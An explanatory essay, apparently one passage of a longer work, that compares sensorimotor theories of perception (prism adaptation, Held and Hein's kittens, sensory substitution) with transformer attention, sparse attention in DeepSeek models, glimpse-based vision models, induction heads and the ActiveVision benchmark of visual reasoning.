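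The psychologist Richard Held tested whether people have to make movements themselves to adapt to a shifted view. As Bermejo and colleagues recount, people looked through a prism that shifted their view sideways, and marked where the corners of a square seemed to be. They corrected for the shift if they had moved their hand while watching it through the prism, but not if an experimenter had moved it or it had stayed still. People also adapted when they walked around wearing prisms, but not when they moved around in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they steered it themselves. Controlling what they saw was therefore not enough in this case, and they had to practise the kind of movement that needed correcting.

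Later results were mixed. Some researchers found as much adaptation with passive movement as with active movement, and a few found it with no movement at all. Critics suggested that people adapt by noticing that they see the hand in one place and feel it in another, a mismatch that is the same whoever moves the hand.

### The kittens in the carousel

Held's most famous experiment, with Alan Hein in 1963, used pairs of kittens that had grown up in the dark. For three hours a day over eight weeks, one kitten walked around a lit carousel and pulled the other along in a carrier, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. The researchers then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides. Held and Hein concluded that visual skill requires self-generated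 movement, which is the learning claim.

A follow-up experiment gave each kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye uncovered while it walked and the other while it rode. The same kitten passed when using the eye that had been uncovered during walking and failed when using the other. A general reluctance to move in response to what they saw might have explained why the kittens that only rode failed in the original experiment, but it cannot explain this difference between eyes.

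Attention is harder to rule out. A later team gave passive kittens toy cars to watch, or let them operate their cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. These kittens passed the cliff test without having walked. Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kittens were still active, because they could move their heads and attend to what interested them. Walking therefore seems unnecessary, but the experiment does not show whether a completely passive animal could learn.

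The cliff test also doesn't show what a kitten sees. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) suggest that the kittens that were carried may have had the same visual experience as those that walked, but hadn't learned to connect it to their leg movements. If so, the experiment is evidence about visually guided movement, not about the constitutive claim.

Work on mice shows more directly that the brain learns contingencies. In normal mice, the visual cortex responds strongly when the scene fails to match the animal's movement. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes mice that grew up with no link between their movement and what they saw. These mice lacked that response until they first experienced normal coupling. Froese and Ortiz-Garin see a flaw in a related virtual-reality study, in which one mouse's walking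 determined what a second mouse saw. The second mouse had no control over its display, and what it saw also bore no regular relation to its own movements. Either problem could have impaired its development.

### Seeing with the skin

Sensory substitution devices deliver information from one sense through another. Paul Bach-y-Rita developed a system for blind people in which a camera drives an array of up to 400 vibrators on the back, forming a coarse image on the skin. Users generally failed to identify objects when the camera was fixed. When they could move it themselves, they succeeded, and with practice they perceived the objects as being in front of them rather than on their skin. When someone unexpectedly zoomed the camera in, one user threw his head back and raised his arms to protect himself, even though the vibrations were on his back.

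A much simpler device, by Charles Lenay, shows how movement can supply information that no single sensation contains. A light sensor on the user's finger produces a beep or a vibration whenever it points at a lamp. The beep is the same at any distance, but the arm has to move differently to keep a near lamp beeping than a far one. Put the lamp straight ahead of the shoulder and measure distance in upper-arm lengths. If the upper arm makes an angle $a$ with the line across the shoulders, and $e$ is the inner angle at the elbow, the lamp's distance is

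$$L = \sin a + \cos a \,\tan(e - a)$$

For a lamp one arm length away, the elbow angle must open from 45 to 67.5 degrees as the upper arm swings forward from 0 to 45 degrees. For a lamp five lengths away, it must open from about 79 to 126 degrees. By mastering this relation, the user feels the lamp's distance without calculating anything. The user soon stops noticing the beeps and senses an object out in space.

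O'Regan and Noë treat the users' failure with a fixed camera as direct confirmation of their theory. This result is certainly evidence for the helping claim, and probably for the learning claim. But a fixed camera also gives less information about an object than a moving one, and the users may have failed for that reason alone.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate the effect of controlling a movement from the effect of the information it produces. They fixed two hand-held devices that turn distance into vibration to one sliding bar. One person moved the bar while the other rested a hand on it, so both received the same vibrations and nearly the same sensations of movement. Both people then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. With 35 pairs, the experiment provided no evidence that the active participants had an advantage beyond the information their movements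 produced. Several participants said they had used strategies that did not rely on perceiving space, which weakens the test. The experiment also measured accuracy, so it does not directly test the constitutive claim, which is about what perceiving is.

### Seeing without moving

The most obvious objection to the constitutive claim is that people can see while completely still. Critics raised it using paralysis, dreams and very brief displays. O'Regan and Noë reply that perceiving requires knowledge of how movement would affect the input, which a perceiver can have without moving. On this view, a paralysed person can see, provided that they once had some control over their visual input.

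Very brief displays leave no time for a saccade, which takes about 150 milliseconds to start. Yet Mary Potter found that people can pick out a target picture from a series shown at 125 milliseconds each. O'Regan and Noë suggest that viewers recognise familiar things from a few distinctive features, and they contrast this with unfamiliar symbols, which required hundreds of trials. They also argue that past experience links a familiar input to its usual contingencies, so the viewer expects movement to have its usual effects. This accounts for recognising a dog in a brief display, but it relies on past movement rather than the present movement that the original theory seemed to require.

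Dreams are a harder problem for the theory, because a dreamer has vivid experiences with closed eyes and no scene to explore. The philosopher and psychologist Antti Revonsuo concluded that the brain alone must be sufficient for experience. O'Regan and Noë accept that brain activity is sufficient during a dream, since the dreamer still has the relevant knowledge. But they expect the details of dreams to be unstable because no outside world keeps them stable, and they cite reports that writing in a dream changes every time the dreamer looks at it. They admit that they could not yet establish that dreams differ from waking perception in this way.

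These replies save the theory but make its constitutive claim harder to test. The original article listed exploring the environment as a basic condition of vision, while the reply requires only knowledge of what exploring would do, which any adult in a passive condition already has. Even identical results for active and passive participants in the sliding-bar experiment would therefore not refute the claim. Scholl and Simons add that this "knowledge" looks much like the internal representation that the theory was supposed to replace, except that it describes changes and not a static scene. O'Regan and Noë concede that the brain must represent the contingencies, and deny only that seeing consists in having an internal picture.

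Scholl and Simons also ask how a shift of attention can count as a sensorimotor act when it leaves the retinal image unchanged. O'Regan and Noë accept that attention can have contingencies of its own, which may be enough for recognising patterns, but they hold that the sensory quality of experience depends on the body. Moving the eyes or head changes the input from a book on the table, and a sudden movement of the book grabs attention. Neither is true of a book in the next room that someone is only thinking about.

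The critics also argued that the theory would attribute experience to machines too easily. Ned Block imagined a person who is paralysed and almost blind, whose few remaining sensorimotor contingencies could be programmed into a laptop. O'Regan and Noë reply that storing a description of the contingencies would not give the laptop practical mastery of them, and that it has no body with which to acquire that mastery. They consider a ping-pong robot too simple to have visual experiences, but think that a robot that used its mastery to deal with the world in a thoughtful and adaptable way would have at least primitive ones.

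### What a system must have

The theory's requirements differ from those for active sampling. An eye that moves along a featureless line receives lawful input but no information gain, because the viewer could have predicted it. The requirements are also weaker than those for awareness, since a guided missile can meet them without any capacity for thought. Pak describes a classic experiment that makes them concrete, in which a ribbon connects a baby's arm or leg to a mobile hanging overhead. For the theory to apply, a system must have:

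1. Actions. The baby can move the limb. O'Regan and Noë's reply about paralysis extends this to a perceiver that could act in the past and still knows what its actions would do.
2. Input that varies lawfully with those actions. Pulling the ribbon moves the mobile, and the baby sees and hears it move. If someone cut the ribbon, a draught might still move the mobile, but the limb would no longer have any effect on it.
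3. A grasp of that variation that guides its behaviour. The baby develops its own pattern of movements to play with the mobile. A baby that kicked at random would produce the same lawful changes without making any use of them.

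## Limited access: the fovea, the whole context and sparse attention

The eye sees fine detail in only one small region at a time, so looking at one thing delays looking at everything else. Standard transformer attention doesn't have this limit, because each head reads every permitted token in the same step. Limited access is the first of the four conditions for active sampling, and a transformer with its whole context in memory does not obviously meet it.

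Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, argue that this difference gives attention different purposes in people and transformers. People have a limited visual field and a small working memory, so they have to choose what to process, mostly one thing after another. As a result, they miss things. In a well-known experiment, half the people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. A transformer with enough computing power processes all its input in parallel. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its attention extracts relationships between tokens, whereas human attention is a way of managing limited processing capacity. They accept that transformer attention is also selective, since giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. They see the lack of a processing limit as one of the transformer's strengths,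 but think engineers could learn from how efficiently people use their limited capacity.

The argument combines two kinds of limit. Light from the gorilla reached the viewers' eyes, so the limit there was on processing. The fovea limits access, and eye movements bring in new detail only because of that limit. A transformer has no limit on access within its context, but it does have something like a limit on processing. A head's output is a vector of the same length whether the context holds ten tokens or a million, and each token's share of it depends on the other tokens' scores. To get half of the attention weight, a token must score 6.9 higher than 999 equally scored others, or 13.8 higher than 999,999.

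Reading the whole context takes far more computing power as the context grows. If a head compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, it makes about 500,000 comparisons for a context of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for one of a million tokens. Engineers have therefore built models that read only part of their context.

### Glimpse models and the success of soft attention

Researchers built systems with limited access before the transformer existed. In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced the recurrent attention model, which classifies an image from a series of "glimpses". Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) describe how it works in *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Each glimpse is sharp only in a small central region and increasingly blurred further out. A memory network combines it with earlier glimpses. From the memory, one network classifies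 the image and another outputs the coordinates for the centre of the next glimpse.

This design meets all four conditions, because the model chooses a location and then receives pixels it could not have computed beforehand. The amount of computation depends on the size of the glimpse instead of the size of the image. Querido and colleagues adapted the design to play video games, and in two of three games it matched a standard agent that received every frame in full.

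Such a system can even develop a fovea by itself. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which a model learned where to place a fixed number of sampling points. It packed them densely in the centre and sparsely at the edges, but only when it could shift its gaze and not zoom. So a fovea looks like a good solution for an observer that can take only a few samples and has to shift its gaze to place them.

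Hard attention reads a chosen part of the input and ignores the rest, unlike the soft attention used in transformers. In 2015, Kelvin Xu and colleagues tried both in *Show, Attend and Tell*, an image-captioning system. For each word, the hard version picked one region of the image at random, favouring those with high weights, while the soft version took a weighted average of all regions. Both used features that another network had already computed from the complete image, so even the hard version selected from stored information.

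Soft attention is much easier to train. In the earlier example, three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 1 and values of 10, 0 and 4 blend to about 7.6. Raising the first score by 0.1 raises the blend by about 0.16, so a training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust each score. A hard reader that always takes the top-scoring token returns 10 before and after the change, which gives the algorithm nothing to calculate an adjustment from. If the hard reader instead draws a token at random, with the soft attention weights as probabilities, its average is also 7.6, but a single draw typically misses that by about 3.5, which hides a change of 0.16. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the network that chose locations by reinforcement learning, which tries many choices and makes the ones that turn out well more likely. They could train the rest of the model with ordinary gradients.

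Glimpse models struggled with natural images for years. According to *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026), they were mostly limited to simple tasks such as recognising digits until 2019, when a model named Saccader correctly classified 75% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. By then, soft attention was the basis of the transformer. Soft attention became dominant because it is easy to train, so its success is not evidence of how closely it resembles looking.

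### DeepSeek's sparse attention

Some recent language models have brought back a form of hard selection. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, introduced its version in an experimental model in September 2025, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains the design. Before the main attention runs, a small scorer called the lightning indexer rates every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\; q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

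The indexer has $H$ small heads with queries $q_{t,j}$ and one shared key $k_s$ per token, all separate from those of the main attention. The weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token and set how much each head counts. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a full context of 128K tokens (131,072), that is one token in 64.

DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict how full attention would distribute its weight. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as its full-attention predecessor, including on long texts. This suggests that most tokens in a long context contribute little to any one prediction, although the model also had a lot of training to adapt to the selection.

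The indexer still has to score the entire preceding text for every query, according to *ADIndex* (2026). It can do this because fewer heads and low-precision arithmetic reduce the computation per comparison by about a factor of ten, according to *IndexCache* (2026).

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in preview in April 2026, compress the context before they search it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer. Some merge the tokens into a quarter as many entries and use an indexer to select which of those to read. Others compress the context by a factor of 128 and read all of the result. In a context of a million tokens, the lighter compression still leaves 250,000 entries, according to the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models. The larger model, V4-Pro, reads 1,024 of them at a time, according to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and the smaller V4-Flash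 reads 512. The heavier compression leaves about 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed.

The latest form is in V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026 and updated in October. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls its selection method a "hierarchical sparse indexer". 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site, explains that in the second half of the network, one layer must scan every visible position to collect a pool of candidates. Later layers search only this pool, which stays the same size however long the context is. DeepSeek calculates, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), that lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the computation per generated token by only about a quarter.

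### Comparison with peripheral vision

This arrangement resembles the division of labour in the eye. Peripheral vision covers a wide field coarsely and helps to determine where the fovea goes next. Similarly, the indexer uses little compute to survey the context and determines which parts the more compute-intensive attention processes. The V4 models resemble the eye even more closely, because some of their layers keep a coarse version of the whole context and the most recent tokens in full detail.

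A saccade brings in detail that peripheral vision could not deliver, but selection in V3.2 and V4 adds no detail. V3.2 has already processed every token in full and stored the result before the query exists, so selection only reduces how much of that result the model reads. V4 loses some detail when it compresses tokens, and selecting a compressed entry does not restore it.

The slow step is also different. A viewer gets the peripheral survey with every fixation at no extra time, but each new fixation takes time. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that the GLM-5 family of models also uses DeepSeek's design, and finds that the survey is the slow part in long contexts, while the computation needed to read the selected tokens stays the same. The 2,048 selected tokens can also be scattered anywhere in the context, and the model attends to them all at once, whereas an eye would need a long series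 of fixations to visit that many places.

Engineers are trying to avoid the full scan. *AttentionIndex* (2026) proposes sorting the keys into groups so that a query can skip most of them. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the model declares a set of context positions, and the indexer scans only those. This choice restricts what the model reads next, so it is closer to looking than what the indexer does alone. But sparse attention has not so far limited what the model receives, because the skipped text has already passed through the network and its keys and values are in the cache.

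### Vision transformers that take glimpses

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so it normally receives the whole image at the same resolution. Gadzicki, Schill and Zetzsche (2025), in *A Sensorimotor Vision Transformer*, describe attention between patches as a virtual saccade. They observe that a standard vision transformer has no built-in way to concentrate on the important patches, so they add one. A fixed filter processes the complete image, ranks the patches by how many corners and similar features they contain, and passes only the top ones to the transformer. With a quarter of the patches, the system used 31% of the memory it needed for all of them and classified 61.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.8% for the full set. The filter selects the patches once, before the transformer has processed any of them, so what the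 transformer extracts from one patch can't guide the selection of another.

CanViT, built by Berreby and colleagues, views a scene through a series of glimpses, each a crop taken at a chosen position and zoom level. Every crop is 128 by 128 pixels, so a wider one covers more of the scene in less detail. CanViT keeps a memory called the canvas, a grid in which each cell corresponds to a fixed part of the scene. Tokens from the glimpse query the canvas through attention to use what the system has already seen, and the canvas then queries the glimpse to update itself. Neither attention operation determines where the system looks next.

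Berreby and colleagues trained CanViT to reconstruct how DINOv3, a vision model that processes whole images, represented a complete scene. The training used a billion glimpses at random positions and zoom levels. They tested CanViT on ADE20K, a benchmark that requires labelling every part of a scene, and scored it by how well the predicted and true regions overlapped. It scored 38.5% after one glimpse and up to 45.9% after more glimpses, while the best earlier glimpse model had reached 27.6%. On ImageNet, it classified 84.5% of images correctly.

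The choice of glimpse is separate, so Berreby and colleagues could swap in different rules for it. Going from wide views to narrow ones worked much better than random choice on ADE20K. Visiting the same views in the opposite order gave a lower peak score, so early glimpses affected how well the system used later ones. Another rule picked the unvisited area where the predicted labels were most uncertain, which improved efficiency further. This is a rough substitute for information gain, because it measures current uncertainty rather than how much a glimpse would reduce it, so the rule would still pick an area that stays ambiguous even close up. A small network trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to look gave the best results for the first few glimpses.

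When CanViT received the same wide view repeatedly, its accuracy rose at first, because the extra processing extracted more from the view, and then fell. The fourth condition for sampling depends on the difference between processing an old observation for longer, as happened here, and making a new one.

Even the worst viewing order beat all earlier glimpse models, and Berreby and colleagues conclude that perception, rather than the choice of where to look, had limited performance. Hassler and colleagues consider that choice more important. Their system, FoAViS, which is not a transformer, samples 4,096 points around each fixation, most densely in the middle, and stores the results in a grid aligned with the image. A small network uses this grid to compute a probability for every location, and the system draws its next fixation from those probabilities. The probabilities come from a softmax,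 as attention weights do, but FoAViS uses them to pick one place and take new samples there, while an attention head uses its weights to blend values it already has.

FoAViS learns where to look by rewarding each fixation for how much it reduces the error on the task:

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}_t - \mathcal{L}_{t+1}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss after $t$ glimpses. For classification, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the system assigns to the right answer. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the average reward for a fixation equals its information gain, so the system learns from experience roughly what an ideal observer would calculate.

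Hassler and colleagues compared FoAViS with a version that learned from random fixations, and with a network that received the whole image at once with the same total number of pixels as four glimpses:

| Test | Random fixations | Learned fixations | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and name a digit among letters | 90.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| ADE20K | 21.8% | 24.3% | 30.7% |
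| COCO-Stuff, another scene-labelling test | 23.2% | 24.9% | 29.7% |

All the fixation results were measured after four glimpses. The two versions performed about equally after the first glimpse, which was always at the centre, so the difference comes from where they looked next and what they learned from doing so. The ImageNet results separate these two effects. Using the other version's fixations raised the randomly trained version's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.3%. The remaining 2.2 points of the gap came from training perception and looking together.

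The learned fixations share some features with human ones. FoAViS tended to avoid places it had just looked at, without being programmed to, and on natural photographs it made more horizontal and vertical jumps than diagonal ones. But its jumps were longer than people's, and it did not follow long jumps with short, local ones as people do. The whole-image network also did better on every test. Unlike an animal, a computer with the complete picture in memory usually doesn't need to look around, so glimpses mainly save computation when images are large.

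### Attention as a priority map

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* uses transformer attention to choose fixations. The system first passes the complete image through DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, as a grid of 14 by 14 patches. An extra token gathers information from all the patches, and its attention weights in the last layer form a map of the image. The system picks the patch with the highest weight and reveals a square of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 patches around it. It then suppresses that area of the map and moves to the patch with the next-highest weight, up to ten times. After each step, DINO and a classifier predict the image's class from the revealed squares alone.

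In vision science, a "priority map" is a map of how worthwhile each location is to look at next. Attention serves as the priority map here, and the separate step of revealing a square corresponds to the saccade.

Accuracy rose much faster with DINO's map than with random squares, and the system recovered most of its full-image accuracy with less than half of the pixels. DINO's map also led to about 5% higher accuracy than maps from two models built to predict where people look. One of these, UNISAL, predicts human gaze better than DINO does, so the most human-like map was not the most useful for classification. However, DINO had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet, the source of the test images.

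More images received the correct label at some point in the sequence than when the classifier saw the full image. But this comparison favors the sequence, which allows ten attempts. The system cannot identify which attempt was right, so it would need a way to decide when to stop in order to benefit.

A more basic weakness of the design as a model of looking is that DINO processes the entire image before the first "saccade", so the squares give the system no new information. The attention map is also fixed, so the content of one square can't affect which square comes next. An earlier system, FoveaTer, solves the second problem by recomputing its attention map after each fixation, but it also starts by processing the full image.

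One variation is closer to the relation between peripheral and foveal vision. DINO computed the map from a shrunken copy of the image, with 8 by 8 patches instead of 14 by 14. The software then revealed the chosen squares at full resolution, so each square added detail that the copy lacked. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original version. However, the system still chose all ten locations before it received the first square.

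## Whether a fixed context can answer a query

The main argument against the likeness has three premises:

1. In active sampling, the observer's choice determines which observation arrives.
2. In a forward pass, the model receives every token in its context before it computes the first query.
3. A query changes only the weights with which a head reads what the model has received.

If all three premises are true, attention is not active sampling. The first comes from the definition of active sampling, and the other two from the way transformers work. The argument covers only a single forward pass, so it does not settle what the tokens added between passes might contribute.

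A defender of the likeness could ask what counts as an observation. In the earlier worked example, the same three tokens gave an output of 7.6 for one query and 1.9 for another. If a head's output is the observation, then the query does determine it. But the output fails a different condition for sampling, because the model could have computed it from what it already held. Let $D$ be the context, $a$ a query and $S$ some fact about the world. The head's output $o$ depends only on $D$ and $a$, and the network computes $a$ from $D$ too. An observer that knew $D$ could therefore work out $o$ in advance, so

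$$H(S \mid D) - H(S \mid D, a, o) = 0$$

and the information gain is zero for every possible query.

This assumes an observer that has already drawn every conclusion from $D$, which no real network has. A traveller with a railway timetable has all the information needed to find the fastest route, but still has to work it out. Attention does this kind of work, and a model that does it badly will give wrong answers. But the traveller can't learn from the timetable whether today's train is late, however carefully they study it.

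### Reading a printed page

Reading seems to be a counterexample, because it is clearly active sampling even though printed words don't respond to a reader any more than cached tokens respond to a query.

Sharp vision covers about two degrees of the visual field, which is enough for one short word, according to *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading*. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that a fixation typically lasts 225 to 250 milliseconds and a saccade typically spans seven to nine letters. Readers skip about 30% of words, and 10–15% of their eye movements are regressions, which go back to earlier text.

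Psychologists use a moving window to measure how much text a reader takes in during one fixation. A computer tracks the reader's eyes and displays normal text only in a window around the point of fixation, with altered text everywhere else. The window moves with the eyes, and the experimenters shrink it until reading suffers.

In *The Span of the Effective Stimulus during Fixations in Reading* (1973), McConkie and Rayner tested six students who were among the best readers in their school. The students read sixteen 500-word passages while the researchers varied the size of the window of unaltered text and the kind of altered text outside it. McConkie and Rayner's better-known article on the method followed in 1975. According to *Enhanced near‑foveal sensitivity in older Chinese readers*, McConkie and Rayner found that skilled readers of English typically perform as well as they can when they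 see four letters to the left of the fixation point and 15 to the right. The span extends further in the direction of reading, and readers get nothing useful from the lines above and below.

Each passage filled six pages, so a page held about 83 words, or roughly 500 characters. A window of 20 characters is 4% of that. Good readers can therefore read normally with 96% of the page garbled, as long as the legible 4% is in the right place at each fixation.

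People look more often when they can see less of the text at once. In a test of 30 people reported in *Correlational analysis of distinct contributions and overlaps*, readers needed a window of about nine visible letters on average to read at normal speed, though individual results ranged from 2 to 18. When the window shrank to four letters on the left and three on the right, they made more fixations, held each one longer, and moved forward in shorter jumps.

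These experiments answer the objection, because the moving window does on a screen roughly what the retina does with any page. A page, like a photograph, can be sampled without responding, and none of the three premises requires a response. They concern what reaches the observer, which changes with each saccade.

A transformer's context is more like a road sign with one short word on it. A driver can see the whole word in a single fixation, so they can concentrate on its first or last letter without receiving more visual input. A transformer can likewise attend to any part of its context without new input, however long the context is, provided that the model has processed all of it.

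### An induction head step by step

Another objection is that a single forward pass may contain a whole scanpath, the sequence of places the eyes visit, because what one layer retrieves can guide the next layer's queries.

The best-understood example is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as part of a circuit of two heads in different layers. If token B followed token A earlier in the context, and A has just appeared again, the circuit makes B more likely as the next token. In the context "red door blue red", for example, it makes "door" more likely.

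1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "door" now also records that "red" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the final "red" produces a query that matches the key of any token with a preceding "red". The key for "door" matches, so the head reads the value for "door" and raises the probability that "door" comes next.

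If the matching key scores 6 and the other three score 0, "door" gets 99.3% of the weight. The circuit needs at least two layers because the match in the second step depends on information added by the first. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form in a short period early on, just as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They consider the evidence that induction heads cause most of this ability to be strong in small models that have only attention layers, but mainly correlational in large models.

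The two steps happen at different tokens. The previous-token head acts at "door", where the mask keeps the later "red" from influencing it. In generated text, the model finishes that step before the second "red" exists. The step is like compiling a book's index without knowing what any reader will look up. By contrast, the same viewer makes both looks in a scanpath, and the first affects where the second goes.

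A chain of lookups at the same token would be closer to active sampling. Suppose the context is "The key is in the tin. The tin is in the shed. To get the key, go to the". At the last token, one layer might retrieve "tin", and a later layer might use "tin" in its query to retrieve "shed". The result of the first lookup then determines where the second one goes, much as a walker uses a signpost to decide where to look next. The objection is right about this kind of dependence. However, "shed" was in the context before the first lookup began, so the second premise is still true. The number of layers also limits the length of the chain.

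Attention could still be compared to active sampling if a single head were treated as the observer and the rest of the network as its surroundings, since the head would then receive something it did not have before. But that definition would also make an active sampler of every program that fetches a number from memory and any part of the brain that receives signals from another part.

Attention also differs from a scanpath in that the position a head attends to can hold information copied from elsewhere in the text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In one text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", put 87% of its weight on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced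 "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 8%. A reader who looks at the word "a" takes in that word, so someone who read the model's attention as a scanpath would misjudge what it had retrieved.

The matching can also be loose. Luger and colleagues found a head that matched rhyming words. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" and then predicted another line break. Other heads matched words across languages, or matched aunts with uncles.

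Sometimes nothing in the context matches a query. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, induction heads often attend to the first token in the sequence when the current token has not appeared before. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when there is no match. A person who can't find a name on one page can turn to the next, but an attention head can't add text to its context.

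### What stays fixed and what changes

In any transformer, the context is fixed during a forward pass in the sense that the input tokens stay the same, but the vectors that represent them change.

In a text generator, the mask fixes a token's keys and values once the model has computed them. In the sentence "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but most people first read it as a noun, get stuck at the second "the", and look back. This backward eye movement, called a regression, lets them process "man" again knowing what comes after it. The model computes its keys and values for "man" from "The old man" alone, so any correction has to go into the vectors of later tokens.

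Image encoders usually have no such mask. Every patch can attend to every other patch, and each layer updates all of their vectors. A brown patch that could be fur or carpet may pick up information from a neighbouring patch that contains an ear, and the next layer uses the updated vector. The patch vectors therefore change during processing, unlike printed words. But these changes come from other patches of the same image, so adding layers cannot reveal the exact shape of an ear that the camera did not resolve.

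Models that answer questions about images combine both arrangements. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the image into patch vectors, another component converts these into tokens, and a language model receives the tokens followed by the question. In a model with a causal mask, such as LLaVA-1.5, the keys and values of the image tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. The model reads from the same encoding whatever the user asks, unlike Yarbus's viewer, who gathered different details from the painting for each question.

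Putting the question before the image partly changes this, because the mask then lets the image tokens attend to the question as they pass through the language model. However, an image encoder that never receives the question still produces the same patch vectors for every question.

### Returning to the same image

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each new token produces new queries that can attend to the image tokens again, based on what the model has worked out so far. *An Exam for Active Observers* describes current models as encoding an image once, as a fixed sequence of tokens, but argues that they might still observe actively by shifting attention among those tokens as their hypotheses change. On this view, whether they do so is a question about their behaviour, not their architecture.

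Its test, ActiveVision, came out in July 2026 and has 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks. Some tasks require scanning a whole image, for example to count closed loops in a tangle of ropes. Others require following a path step by step, such as a route through a maze, or comparing fine details in different places. For each item, a program drew shapes and paths at random, so the correct answer was known exactly, and an image generator turned the drawing into a realistic picture. A short description of the picture would leave out details needed to answer, so a model can't easily describe it once and then reason from that description.

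| Participant | Without tools | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Three people (average) | 96.1% | Not applicable |

GPT-5.5 had the best result without tools but scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. It answered nine of the 85 items correctly, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between models and people, however, is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 got only two items right when it did not reason before answering, and the same number when it received the question without the image. Raising its reasoning effort to the maximum increased the cost almost a hundredfold and added seven correct answers.

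Models consistently counted too few items, and they missed a larger share in more crowded pictures. When listing what lay along a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and no model completed a single path correctly. On some comparison tasks, models in several runs reported no differences on nearly every test item.

The agents could write code and inspect the image in pieces. When an agent crops and enlarges part of a picture, its choice of crop determines which pixels it processes next, which is closer to a saccade than anything attention does. But the agents also used code to measure shapes and count regions, so the improvement doesn't show how much inspecting the image in pieces helped. They did best on the comparison tasks, where code could replace visual inspection, scoring 43–66%, and none of them solved any of the rope tangles. In one maze, an agent's code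 misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the resulting route even though the mistake was visible in its own picture of the route. The agents averaged 12 to 15 minutes per item, compared with 34 seconds for people.

ActiveVision shows that having a whole image in context does not give a model what people get from looking around it, but it scores only answers, so it can't show why. When a model fails, the encoder may have lost the relevant detail, or the model may have attended to the wrong place, or found the right detail and miscounted. A high score would also be ambiguous, because a model with a detailed enough encoding might solve every item in one pass, without revisiting any part of the image.

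Zhang and colleagues separated two of these explanations. They asked four models about text in photographs, such as the name on a sign, and sorted the photographs by how much of the image the text occupied. To see where a model attended, they compared its attention when asked the question with its attention when asked for a general description of the image. In most layers, the models attended more to the correct region than to other regions of the same size. This difference was about equally strong whether their answers were right or wrong.

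So the models found the right region but often could not read it. Zhang and colleagues then added an enlarged crop of the correct region to the context. When the text occupied less than 0.5% of the image, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.8% to 75.6% for GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time. In an image cut into 24 by 24 patches, text of that size covers fewer than three patches, and more attention to them can't restore letters that the patches don't resolve.

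The crop might also have helped by emphasising the right region. If that were the main reason, it should have helped about as much with large text, but LLaVA-1.5 gained only about six points there. The added detail therefore seems to explain most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also chose crops automatically, using the model's own attention among other signals, and this improved accuracy without any training.

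Models may also attend less to the image as they reason. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that attention to image tokens weakens as a model generates text, and that this accompanies hallucinations. *Remember-R1* (2026) calls the problem "visual forgetting" and describes putting the image or parts of it back into the context as one remedy. *Beyond Static Visual Tokens* (2026) objects that such methods keep returning to the same fixed patches and have no model of where to look next. *AVTR* (2026) instead trains a model to generate visual reflections on earlier observations, which improved the average score on 16 tests by 4.5 points. As with CanViT's repeated view of a scene, the gain came from processing an old observation further.

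A model can also have access to everything in its context and still answer as if it had received only part of it. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that required several images, then repeated the questions with only one image visible and the others greyed out. For three models, 75–85% of the wrong answers given with all images visible matched an answer that the same model gave from a single image. A wrong option picked at random would have matched about half the time.

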